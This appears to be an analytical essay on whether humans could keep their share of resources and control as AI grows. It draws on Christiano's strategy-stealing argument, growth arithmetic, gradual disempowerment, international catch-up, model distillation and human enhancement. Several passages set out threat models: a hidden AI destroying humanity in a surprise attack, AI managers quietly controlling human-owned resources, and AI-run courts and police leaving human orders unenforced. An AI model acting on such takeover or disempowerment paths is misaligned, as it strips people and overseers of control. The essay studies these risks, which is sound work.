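The guarantee is weaker when the sides are closer in size. Suppose five players have $2 each and pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group then pays $1 to everyone in the smaller group. If two partners always pick different colours, the other three finish with at most $5, so their share of the money falls from 60% to half or less.

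A minority has no general guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, the prize goes to everyone who picked the most popular number. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number between 1 and 1,000, each outsider has one chance in a thousand of matching it. The argument therefore applies to humans only while they hold most of the resources.

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), considers a world where humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence. This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, that any strategy an AI could use to gain long-run influence is also open to humans with similar resources. Christiano means flexible influence, which people can decide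 how to use later.

Humans need an option as good as the AI's and the ability to find it, though they don't have to imitate the AI exactly. Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources depends on where a player is and what it already has. Copying a rival therefore means working out how it turns its circumstances into resources, and she doesn't know how to do this in general. Both sides also have to survive long enough to compete. If a hidden AI could destroy humanity in a surprise attack, humans couldn't use the same strategy against an opponent they didn't know existed.

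### How small differences in growth add up

Suppose the human side's holdings grow at a rate $g_H$ and the AI side's at $g_A$. If they start at $H_0$ and $A_0$, the ratio between them after $t$ years is

$$\frac{A(t)}{H(t)} = \frac{A_0}{H_0}\, e^{(g_A - g_H)t}$$

Shares stay constant if the rates are equal, but if one side's rate stays even slightly higher, that side eventually owns nearly everything. The table shows how long this takes if humans start with 99%.

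| AI side's lead in annual growth | Human share falls to 90% | To 50% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 2,400 years | 4,600 years | 9,200 years |
| 1 point | 240 years | 460 years | 920 years |
| 5 points | 48 years | 92 years | 184 years |
| 20 points | 12 years | 23 years | 46 years |

Humans can become much richer even as their share of resources falls. If their holdings grow by 3% a year and the AI side's grow by 4%, humans will be about a million times richer by the time their share falls to half of the total.

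Growth can't continue at these rates for thousands of years, and this limits how far the shares can drift. Suppose humans start with 99% of resources and AI holdings can grow a millionfold before growth stops. If the human growth rate is 90% of the AI rate, human holdings grow about 250,000-fold and the human share falls only to 96%. If the human rate is half the AI rate, human holdings grow a thousandfold and the human share falls to 9%. These results don't depend on how long the growth takes.

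It also matters whether a disadvantage grows along with the economy. Suppose humans have to spend a fixed amount $c$ each year on staying alive, but otherwise their holdings grow at the same rate $g$ as the AI side's. Then

$$H(t) = \left(H_0 - \frac{c}{g}\right)e^{gt} + \frac{c}{g}$$

If humans start with 99 units, grow them by 10% a year and lose one unit a year, they end up roughly where they would have been if they had started with 89 units and lost nothing. Against an AI side that starts with one unit, their share settles at 98.9%. If they started with only nine units, the same annual loss would eventually use up everything they had. A fixed loss therefore has little effect on a party that starts with enough resources, while losing a constant fraction of growth keeps reducing a party's share however much it started with.

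### Where the human side could fall behind

Humans don't need to do any of the work themselves to keep up with AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values protect. If a parent hires a guard for their children, the guard does the labour but the parent's values direct it. Carlsmith expects biological humans to be very uncompetitive workers at the limits of technology. But AI systems could compete on their behalf, and the human side would then fall behind only if serving human values made those systems less effective.

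Humans' share of resources might shrink because an AI may be easier to direct towards some goals than others. Developers can count clicks, for example, but they can't easily measure whether a system is giving people what they would want after careful thought. If humans can trust only weaker systems, their capital will earn less each year than a rival's. A technologically mature civilisation would have training methods that remove this disadvantage, if such methods are possible, but humans might have lost much of their share by then. Christiano also worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

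Commenting on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argues that an AI that respects its user's wishes may also respect the user's mistakes, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. An unaligned rival could use such a strategy without waiting for anyone to understand it. Christiano replies that a user could ask the AI to make money and keep them in control of it, without choosing the methods. Wei Dai objects that Christiano's earlier descriptions of safe AI involved much narrower instructions, such as scheduling an appointment.

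Christiano answers that those narrow systems were only a step in training. The AI that people eventually use would learn from a still more capable one, so it would know as much as an unaligned AI about which resources are useful. This would solve the problem if it worked, but it requires training to preserve the user's real wishes as the systems become more capable, which is the hardest part of alignment.

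The two also disagree about impatience. Christiano suggests that people who care less about the distant future would lose influence over it only once, and the competition would then continue as before. Wei Dai replies that a single loss could still deprive humanity of much of the future's value. The growth formula supports Christiano if people spend part of their wealth once and then invest as patiently as the AI. If they keep spending a larger part of their income than the AI does, their share keeps falling.

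Human bodies are another weakness. Keeping them alive takes a roughly fixed amount of resources, which the richer side can easily spare, but protecting them could take far more. If a hostile AI keeps building weapons as it grows, humans have to devote more and more resources to defence.

Moral limits can also reduce growth. Humans and their AI systems may refuse to lie, steal or use profitable methods that cause suffering, while a rival does all three. Carlsmith adds that some agents might gain an advantage by worrying less about whether their successors share their values, because they could copy and redesign themselves quickly while more careful agents spent time checking each new version.

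Carlsmith is most worried about rivals that want only to grow, which he compares to locusts. Most agents want resources for some further purpose, even if only to make paperclips, so they have a reason not to waste resources and can agree with humans to slow a wasteful race. A locust-like agent might burn most of what it captures to reach the next source of energy slightly sooner. Humans couldn't copy this without giving up what they wanted the resources for, and they couldn't negotiate an end to the race because the rival values the race itself. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require preventing such agents from arising or becoming powerful, but he warns that enforcing this could require frightening amounts of central control.

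In a December 2025 keynote, Beren Millidge argued that competition is less hostile to human values than this suggests. Human kindness and anger at cheats evolved under fierce competition, because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. When one species becomes very successful, others can also benefit from specialising against it, which helps explain why the ocean contains many kinds of plankton instead of one.

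This is a reasonable answer to the worry about moral limits, since a party known to keep its word can attract allies. But Millidge lists conditions for this kind of cooperation, including roughly equal power, communication and a memory of who cheated. He points out that a party can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all the others combined. A coalition can restrain such a party, but humans would also need to be useful enough for the coalition to include them.

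### Who accumulates capital after full automation

Until now, the economy has partly corrected unequal growth in wealth. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that equipment needs workers to use it, so a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulate equipment, each new piece earns less and workers become more valuable. Advanced AI and robots would end this because the machines could operate one another. Nearly all income would then go to owners, and those who saved most and earned the highest returns would hold a growing share of wealth.

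A side's holdings grow at roughly its rate of return multiplied by the fraction of its income that it saves. If both sides earn 10% a year, but the AI side saves everything while humans spend a tenth of their income, human holdings grow at 9% and AI holdings at 10%. This is the one-point difference that halves the human share in 460 years. Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with rich and poor humans, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI that owns property and has no wish to spend. They also note that AI systems may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy, which would help an AI keep saving.

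Willingness to take risks also affects who ends up with the resources. The Kelly rule divides money between investments to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel write that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run. Humans could ask an AI to apply the rule for them, so this needn't favour AIs.

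Ownership among humans is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American wealth scores 0.75 and holdings of public shares score over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. These barriers to investing mostly affect the division of wealth among humans, since AI systems without property can't buy the shares either. Humans could keep 99% of all resources while most of them owned almost nothing, and it is uncertain whether the few owners would use their wealth to protect everyone else.

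Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that the forecast combines several separate questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether some investors earn higher returns than others. The last question is probably the most important for how resources are divided between humans and AI. If humans could always get the same returns as AI systems, they could keep their share by saving as much.

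Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive tax on capital to limit inequality, though it would need international agreement because owners can move their investments abroad. They also suggest requiring people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American law requires of charitable foundations. A similar rule for AI systems that own property would directly slow the growth of their wealth.

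The sources of income would change again near technological maturity. Natural resources now earn about 5% of the world's income, but Trammell and Patel expect this to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the available space, because land, unlike robots, could not be produced in a full world. Humans who kept their land and energy rights would then keep their share of income without saving anything. They could still lose it by selling those rights, so a rule against selling might protect the human share better than a right to own property.

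### When the bigger economy grows faster

The formula for diverging shares assumes that each side's growth rate is constant. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers economies whose growth speeds up as they get larger. Once AI can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output and still more workers. He illustrates this with the equation

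$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the starting size and $k$ sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is proportional to the economy's current size. If one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, the larger has 67% of the total when it reaches 120, 86% when it reaches 600 and 98% when it reaches 6,000. The equation eventually gives an infinite economy, so it can describe only a limited period.

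Trade changes the result, because a country with a quarter of the world's output couldn't outgrow the rest if the other countries traded with one another. Their combined economy would be larger and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share with a lead in AI, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

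The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology. Davidson considers the risk of copying the most convincing objection and expects a lot of it by default. For instance, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German firms that already have factories and workers. The new robots would then be built in Germany, where it would be hard to keep their design secret. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

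If humans start with 99% of the economy, growth of this kind would favour them. AIs with a separate economy would fall too far behind to catch up. But humans would probably depend on AI labour, so the two economies would be hard to separate. The AI economy could grow as fast as the human one if most of its growth came from trade with humans.

A bloc might also split after winning. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom cut off the other 49. Later, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join a human bloc against AIs, or a mixed bloc against other humans, would have reason to ask who might be excluded next. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent this.

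Accelerating growth mainly matters before technological maturity. Once there is almost nothing left to invent, doubling the number of factories still doubles how many new ones they can build, but the factories themselves no longer improve. The growth rate would level off, at perhaps a doubling every few weeks according to Davidson, and would fall as energy and materials ran short. A lead gained while growth was accelerating could still last. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that first dominated the economy here might claim far more resources in space. If countries gained new resources only in proportion to their size, the leading country's share would stay the same.

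### Ownership without control

Humans may legally own resources without controlling them. If humans own 99% of all resources but AI managers decide what happens to half of that, humans effectively control 49.5%. Similarly, Carlsmith's hired guard protects the children only as long as the guard follows the parent's instructions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any AI trying to seize it. Today's economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators can't ignore the population completely. If AI systems do these jobs better, firms and governments that keep humans involved will lose to those that don't. These pressures reinforce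 one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people become richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy, as in the example where they grow a million times richer but end up with half of it. In absolute disempowerment, AI activity bids up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Humans with enough capital could avoid the second outcome, but only if courts and governments continued to enforce their claims. Someone who lives entirely on investments can't earn back lost savings the way a worker can.

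In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power once states no longer need their labour. But he sees little reason for all humans to lose power if AI systems do what their owners want. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would still give the orders, so power would become concentrated among a few people. On this view, humanity as a whole could lose its share to AI only if the AI systems were misaligned.

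Davidson's objection is convincing for sudden or obvious losses of control. Owners who saw their AI managers filling warehouses with useless products would replace them. It is less convincing if the owners can't tell what their managers are doing, or if each owner fears that interfering would mean losing to competitors. Some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich for a century and left an AI in charge afterwards.

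Human owners could keep their legal position long after losing control of their resources, as British monarchs have for centuries. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say over what it collects or how the government spends it. Parts of that change were sudden and violent, however. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Human owners might likewise notice that they were losing control and fight to keep it while they still had the means.

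Whether they could win would depend on who carried out their decisions. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive today because banks will stop accepting the old executive's signature and a court will back the replacement. If AI systems also ran the banks, the courts and the police, a human owner could give a legal order that no human had the power to enforce.

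## What catch-up between nations shows about closing a gap

Humans could keep their share of the world's matter and energy and still fall behind if they got less out of each unit than AI systems did. To close that part of the gap, they would have to learn to do what AI systems can already do. Poorer countries have been trying to catch up with richer ones in this way since the industrial revolution, and economists have measured how often they succeed and how long it takes.

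### Why a follower can grow faster than the leader

A follower country can copy technology that a leading country has to discover. In the model in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995), copying costs less than discovery over some range, so followers grow faster until rising copying costs slow them down. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had argued more broadly, in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), that backwardness may lead a country to industrialise at a different speed and by a different route. In his account, large banks financed much of Germany's industry, and in Russia the state did.

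Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explains the follower's advantage by how outdated its machines are. Suppose the best available machines improve by 2% a year. A leader that replaces a machine that was the best available ten years ago gets one that is 22% more productive. If a follower's ten-year-old machine was already thirty years out of date when it was new, replacing it with the best available brings a gain of 121%. The follower can get this gain only once, so catching up tends to slow as the gap narrows.

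Abramovitz says a backward country needs "social capability" to catch up, meaning technical competence together with suitable political, commercial and financial institutions. The countries with the most potential are technologically backward but socially advanced, such as Japan and much of western Europe after 1945. He admits that nobody knows exactly what social capability is or how to measure it. This makes the idea hard to test, because one can always blame a failure to catch up on a lack of it.

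His evidence comes from 16 countries between 1870 and 1979. The rank correlation between a country's initial output per hour of work and its later growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean the countries grew in exactly the reverse order of their starting positions. The pattern broke down between 1938 and 1950, when the correlation was +0.48. The choice of countries is also a problem, because all 16 were rich by the end. *Convergence and Modernization Revisited* (Barro, 2012) describes a test over the same period of 22 countries chosen by their income in 1870, in which the poorer ones did not catch up.

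Followers can also overtake the leader. Britain produced 14% more per hour worked than the United States in 1870 and 19% less in 1913. Abramovitz suggests that a country's social capability sometimes grows while it is catching up, in which case the country may not slow down as it draws level.

### How quickly a gap closes

The standard equation comes from Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*. Let $y(t)$ be a country's income per person after $t$ years, adjusted for the general advance of technology, and let $y^*$ be the level it is heading for. Then

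$$\log y(t) = e^{-\beta t}\log y(0) + \left(1 - e^{-\beta t}\right)\log y^*$$

$\beta$ is the fraction of the remaining gap in log income that closes each year. Estimates cluster around 2%, a regularity that Barro calls the "iron law of convergence". At that speed, half the gap closes in $\ln 2/0.02$, or about 35 years, and 90% in 115 years. A country that starts with a tenth of the leader's income and is heading for the same level would have 32% of the leader's income after 35 years and 79% after 115.

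This is much slower than the simplest version of the theory implies. Barro and Sala-i-Martin calculate that poor countries would close half the gap in 5.5 years if they lacked only buildings and machines. Counting education and skills as capital too raises the figure to 27 years, which is close to the actual time, possibly because a country can install equipment quickly but needs a generation or more to train the people who use it.

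The 2% figure describes countries or regions that are heading for similar levels, such as the American states, where the estimate for 1880 to 1988 is 1.75% a year. For a more varied group of countries, it holds only after economists allow for differences in factors such as education and institutions. Barro warns that a country like North Korea might never catch up unless these factors improved.

### Whether poor countries are catching up

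Without those allowances, the long-run record shows divergence. Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time* (2018) quotes the economist Lant Pritchett's estimate, from *Divergence, Big Time* (1997), that the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries grew about fivefold from 1870 to 1990.

The trend then seemed to reverse. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found that incomes diverged by 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 but converged by 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. Growth sped up in poorer countries, while the richest quarter of countries went from growing fastest in the 1980s to slowest after 2000. Over the same period, the policies, institutions and education of poorer countries became more like those of rich ones. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) reached a similar conclusion and attributed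 the convergence mostly to faster growth in the developing world.

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian have since changed their minds, in a January 2026 essay titled *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. According to Hoffman, in *Is GDP a Kind of Factory?*, they now think the trend has reversed. Hoffman also describes the writer David Oks's explanation, that China's building boom raised incomes in countries exporting copper, iron, oil and soybeans, and that their growth collapsed when Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s. Kremer and colleagues had found the same trend after leaving out resource-rich countries, which suggests that commodities weren't the only cause, but their data ended too early to show a reversal. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) now refers to "nearly a lost decade of convergence", and Fortune (2026) reports from the same publication that nearly half of developing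 economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019.

Imam (2026) estimates in *Convergence from Above* that about a third of the convergence measured between 1960 and 2019 came from rich countries falling back towards a level that their investment, population and skills could support, rather than from poorer countries catching up. Humans probably can't count on AI falling back in this way at technological maturity, because an AI side would have little reason to lose technology it already had.

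The speed of catch-up matters greatly over a century. *Global Productivity*, a World Bank study, estimates that the income gap closed by 1.5% a year in the fastest recent decade, after allowing for differences between countries. Mendez (2026), in *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, estimates only 0.36% a year since 2000. The table applies these rates to a country that starts with a tenth of the leader's income and is converging on the leader's level.

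| Share of the gap closed each year | Years to close half | Income after 50 years, as a share of the leader's | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 43% | 73% |
| 1.5% | 46 | 34% | 60% |
| 0.7% | 99 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.36% | 190 | 15% | 20% |

Some economists doubt that poor and rich countries are heading for the same level. Johnson and Papageorgiou (2020), in *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?*, concluded that developing countries as a group had made no progress in closing the gap in fifty years. Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Comment on "Converging to Convergence"*, object that Kremer and colleagues made no allowance for lasting differences between countries. With that allowance, each country moves towards its own long-run level at 10% a year or more, and those levels stay far apart. Kremer and colleagues accept the calculation but reply that it removes the differences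 they wanted to follow. The objection is serious for humans and AI systems, because people might improve very quickly and then stop at a ceiling of their own.

A country can also have a technology and hardly use it. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), followed 25 technologies over two centuries. New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after their invention than they used to, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. They attribute a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence in incomes to late arrival, and the twentieth-century divergence to low use. Measuring only whether humans had access to a mature technology would miss a gap in how much they used it.

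### What happens when the leader stops moving

All these followers were chasing leaders that were still growing. A follower that stays ten years behind a leader growing at 2% a year has 82% of the leader's level. If the leader grows at 30% a year, a follower ten years behind has only 7%. When the leader stops growing, the follower catches up ten years later in both cases.

A constant delay is optimistic, though, because copying costs money and a follower may decide that more of it isn't worthwhile. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, model this decision. In their model copying gets easier the further behind a country is, so a country that grows more slowly than the leader eventually falls far enough behind to speed up again. In the long run it grows at the leader's rate but stays at a fixed fraction $q^*$ of the leader's technology:

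$$q^* = \left(\frac{K}{\rho + g}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

Here $g$ is the leader's growth rate, $\rho$ measures how impatient the follower's people are, and $\varepsilon$ measures how quickly copying gets harder as the follower catches up. $K$ combines the follower's ability to absorb new methods, the profit from using them, the security of property and the cost of adoption. So even when copying is freely available, the gap freezes at a size that depends mostly on the follower.

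Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the leader keeps growing, but their formula can also be used to estimate what technological maturity might do. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1, $\rho$ is 3% and $g$ is 2%, and the follower has settled at 40% of the leader's level. If $g$ falls to zero, the follower rises to 67% and stops there, because the remaining technologies cost more to adopt than they are worth to it. If its people were also half as impatient, it would catch up completely. The end of discovery therefore helps followers a lot, but a follower will stay behind if it can't absorb the last technologies or doesn't care enough about the distant future to pay for them.

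Followers would also benefit at maturity because they would not have to switch from copying to inventing. A country near the frontier has to make that switch, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that powerful established firms may prevent it.

### Copying a bomb and copying a fighter

Governments try hardest to copy when their security depends on it, so weapons are a useful test. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Earlier that summer, the CIA had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and their designers copied it closely.

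Espionage explains less of this than one might expect. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. It had excellent physicists and a government that gave them almost anything they asked for. It also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which had been the greatest uncertainty for the United States. But it couldn't steal plutonium, so it had to find uranium and build reactors, which took years even with the spies' help.

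Copying a rival's weapons seems to have become harder over the past century. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. Despite years of cyber-espionage against American contractors, China took until 2017 to put its competitor, the J-20, into service, and the J-20 at first relied on Russian engines.

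Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A military aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s, and a small fault in one can disrupt many others. Engineers learn to manage these interactions through long experience. Much of what they learn is shared across a team and never written down, so stolen blueprints omit much of what a copier needs. If Gilli and Gilli are right, the advantage of backwardness shrinks as technology advances, and it could be very small for the most complex machines of a mature civilisation.

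Their case has weakened a little, because China has since fitted the J-20 with Chinese engines. The two programmes also had different aims. A fighter has to beat the enemy's fighter, while a crude atomic bomb deters almost as well as a refined one.

### Copying AI models

AI is now itself being copied rapidly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier needs only the stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, not its code or internal parameters. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

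How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. Reuters reported in November that one American official said the US government considers it the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with those developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, and they are only some months behind the strongest released American models. The leading American companies also have better models they haven't released, which outsiders can't distil.

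Gilli and Gilli's argument implies that the delay should have been longer, since a leading AI model is at least as complex as a fighter. The delay was probably shorter because developers can train another model directly on a leading model's answers and so copy much of its skill, whereas engineers can't learn how to make an F-22's engine by watching the plane fly.

Hardware hasn't spread in the same way. Chinese developers' models are months behind in what they can do, but their largest data centres are far smaller. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. The estimate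 covers only two sites, so the national gap could be larger or smaller.

### Where the comparison fails

In every country that caught up, people had the same kind of brain as people in the leading country. A child in Seoul could learn whatever a child in Chicago could, given the same schooling, so South Korea had to change its schools and firms but didn't have to change people's brains. Humans catching up with AI systems would lack this advantage unless they altered their own minds through enhancement or uploading.

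Economists have studied a milder version of the problem under the name "inappropriate technology". Seed companies, for example, breed crops to resist the pests of rich countries, but farmers elsewhere face different pests. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that mismatches like this account for up to 20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries. The mismatch between software and brains could be far worse, because many of the methods that make AI capable, such as adding a skill by copying a file, may have no equivalent for neurons. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* finds that productivity gaps between countries persist even though technology spreads, because of differences in geography and institutions. Differences in biology might be at least as hard to overcome.

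The human side can get around this by using AI tools that people could never have built or fully understood, just as a country can fly jets without knowing how to make the engines. Distillation suggests that the human side's AI systems, if they stayed loyal, could learn from a rival's in months, even if no human could.

AI could also be a better teacher than any leading country has been. Experienced engineers' know-how has usually spread when they moved abroad or trained others in person. An AI system with the same knowledge could explain it to millions of people at once, at each person's own pace. This would remove much of the delay in building skills, but people would still be limited by how fast their brains can learn.

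An AI side might also be unwilling to teach. Leading countries have often wanted to stop followers from learning, but they have seldom managed it. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789 and built cotton-spinning machines in Rhode Island largely from memory. American AI companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors, with limited success. An AI side might be much better at keeping people from learning. If it ran the schools, laboratories and networks that people learned from, it could decide what they found out. It also would not have human factory workers who could leave with what they had learned, as Slater did.

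Equal know-how doesn't make two parties equal in size either. Danish workers produce roughly as much per hour as American ones, but the United States has more than fifty times as many people, and Denmark's productivity has never made it a comparable power. Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling* puts China's income per head at only 33.5% of the American level in 2026, up from 29.2% in 2021. But China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its economy is already some 1.4 times as large on the same measure. Humans who learned everything that AI systems knew, but held a fiftieth of the resources, would be in Denmark's position relative to the United States.

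## How far biological humans can be enhanced

Countries have caught up with the leading country without changing anyone's brain, but humans may need enhancement to catch up with AI systems. Enhancement means raising a biological human's mental abilities through genetic changes, drugs, implants or closely coupled tools. So far, tools have made far more difference than any change to the brain itself.

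### Choosing embryos

Fertility clinics usually create several embryos and transfer one to the uterus. Some companies now read each embryo's DNA and combine the tiny effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. Parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score. Compared with a random choice, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

$$15 \times i_n \times \sqrt{r^2/2}$$

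The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and $r^2$ is the share of IQ differences between people that the score explains. The formula halves this share because siblings vary genetically half as much as the whole population. $i_n$ is how many standard deviations the best of $n$ embryos is above the average one. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand, so each extra embryo soon adds very little.

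| IQ differences the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 2.7 points | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 19.8 |

Published estimates of the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos range from about 3 to 9 points, mostly because they assume different values of $r^2$. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives an $r^2$ of 4.9% for a 2022 score and treats 14%, from a large sibling study, as the most such a score could ever explain. The 33% figure comes from *Embryo selection*, a 2016 analysis. The best score available then would have gained about 3 points.

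The American company Nucleus Genomics says its newest model explains about 19%. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's figure of 14.3 IQ points is the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points. Measurement error may partly explain why 19% exceeds the supposed maximum of 14%, since a short, unreliable intelligence test makes genes look less important than they are.

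Nobody has followed children born after this kind of selection to see whether the predictions come true. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, explains that most scores come from studies of Europeans and predict less well for other people. Scores can also go out of date, because a variant that helped people do well at school in one century may not help in another. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening even for diseases, and that choosing embryos for intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

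Even if the 7-point estimate is right, the gain is small and slow. The Infinitesimal notes that a person's IQ score changes by an average of 8 points when they retake the test a month later. At 7 points a generation, five generations would gain 35 points in about 150 years, provided the scores stayed accurate and useful variation didn't run out.

A faster method might allow repeated rounds of embryo selection without raising a generation of children between them. Researchers would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them and select again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that five rounds of choosing the best of ten could raise IQ by up to 65 points. From the average of 100, that would be an IQ of up to 165, which very few people reach. The estimate assumes that genetic effects keep adding up in the same way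 at such extremes, which nobody has tested.

### Editing genes

Editing could go further than selection because it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV, and he went to prison for it. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) models the effects of editing many variants at once. It estimates that ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, and that five would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

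Intelligence would be much harder to change. The cholesterol result depends on rare variants with very large effects, and researchers know of no variants that raise intelligence by nearly as much. Visscher and colleagues write that a typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. A gain of 15 points would therefore take at least 100 such changes, and probably many more.

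Visscher and colleagues think it may become possible to edit tens or hundreds of genetic variants in about thirty years. But geneticists mostly don't know which variants cause a difference and which sit near the cause on the chromosome. If two out of ten edits target variants that have no effect, a trait such as blood pressure changes by about a fifth less than planned. Edits can also change DNA outside the intended target. And since most variants affect several traits, a large change in one trait could make an embryo unviable.

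Tools for editing human embryos are improving. Moran, in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*, reports that scientists at Columbia University have made precise changes in human embryos without the chromosome damage that conventional CRISPR editing causes. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that hopes to repair disease-causing genes this way. Repairing one faulty gene is far easier than improving a healthy brain. By technological maturity the practical obstacles would presumably be gone, and the remaining limit would be how good a brain made of neurons can be.

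### Brain implants

Brain–computer interfaces record neural activity and translate it into text, speech or movement. They have improved quickly for people who can't speak. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a patient who used one for two years without researchers present. In September 2026 the company Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant could hold a live phone conversation in her own words.

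Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports the speeds that a woman with the paralysing disease ALS reached after more than a month of training. She produced about 80 characters a minute with over 95% accuracy when she tried to speak aloud, and about 110 with over 90% accuracy when she spoke silently. Chinese words average around one and a half characters, so this is roughly 50 to 70 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation.

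These devices restore an ability that most people already have. To enhance a healthy person, an implant would have to convey information faster than the mouth and hands can, and the brain may be too slow for that. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister estimated how much information people convey or act on in tasks ranging from typing to memory contests. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Other tasks gave similar results, even though the senses take in around a billion bits a second.

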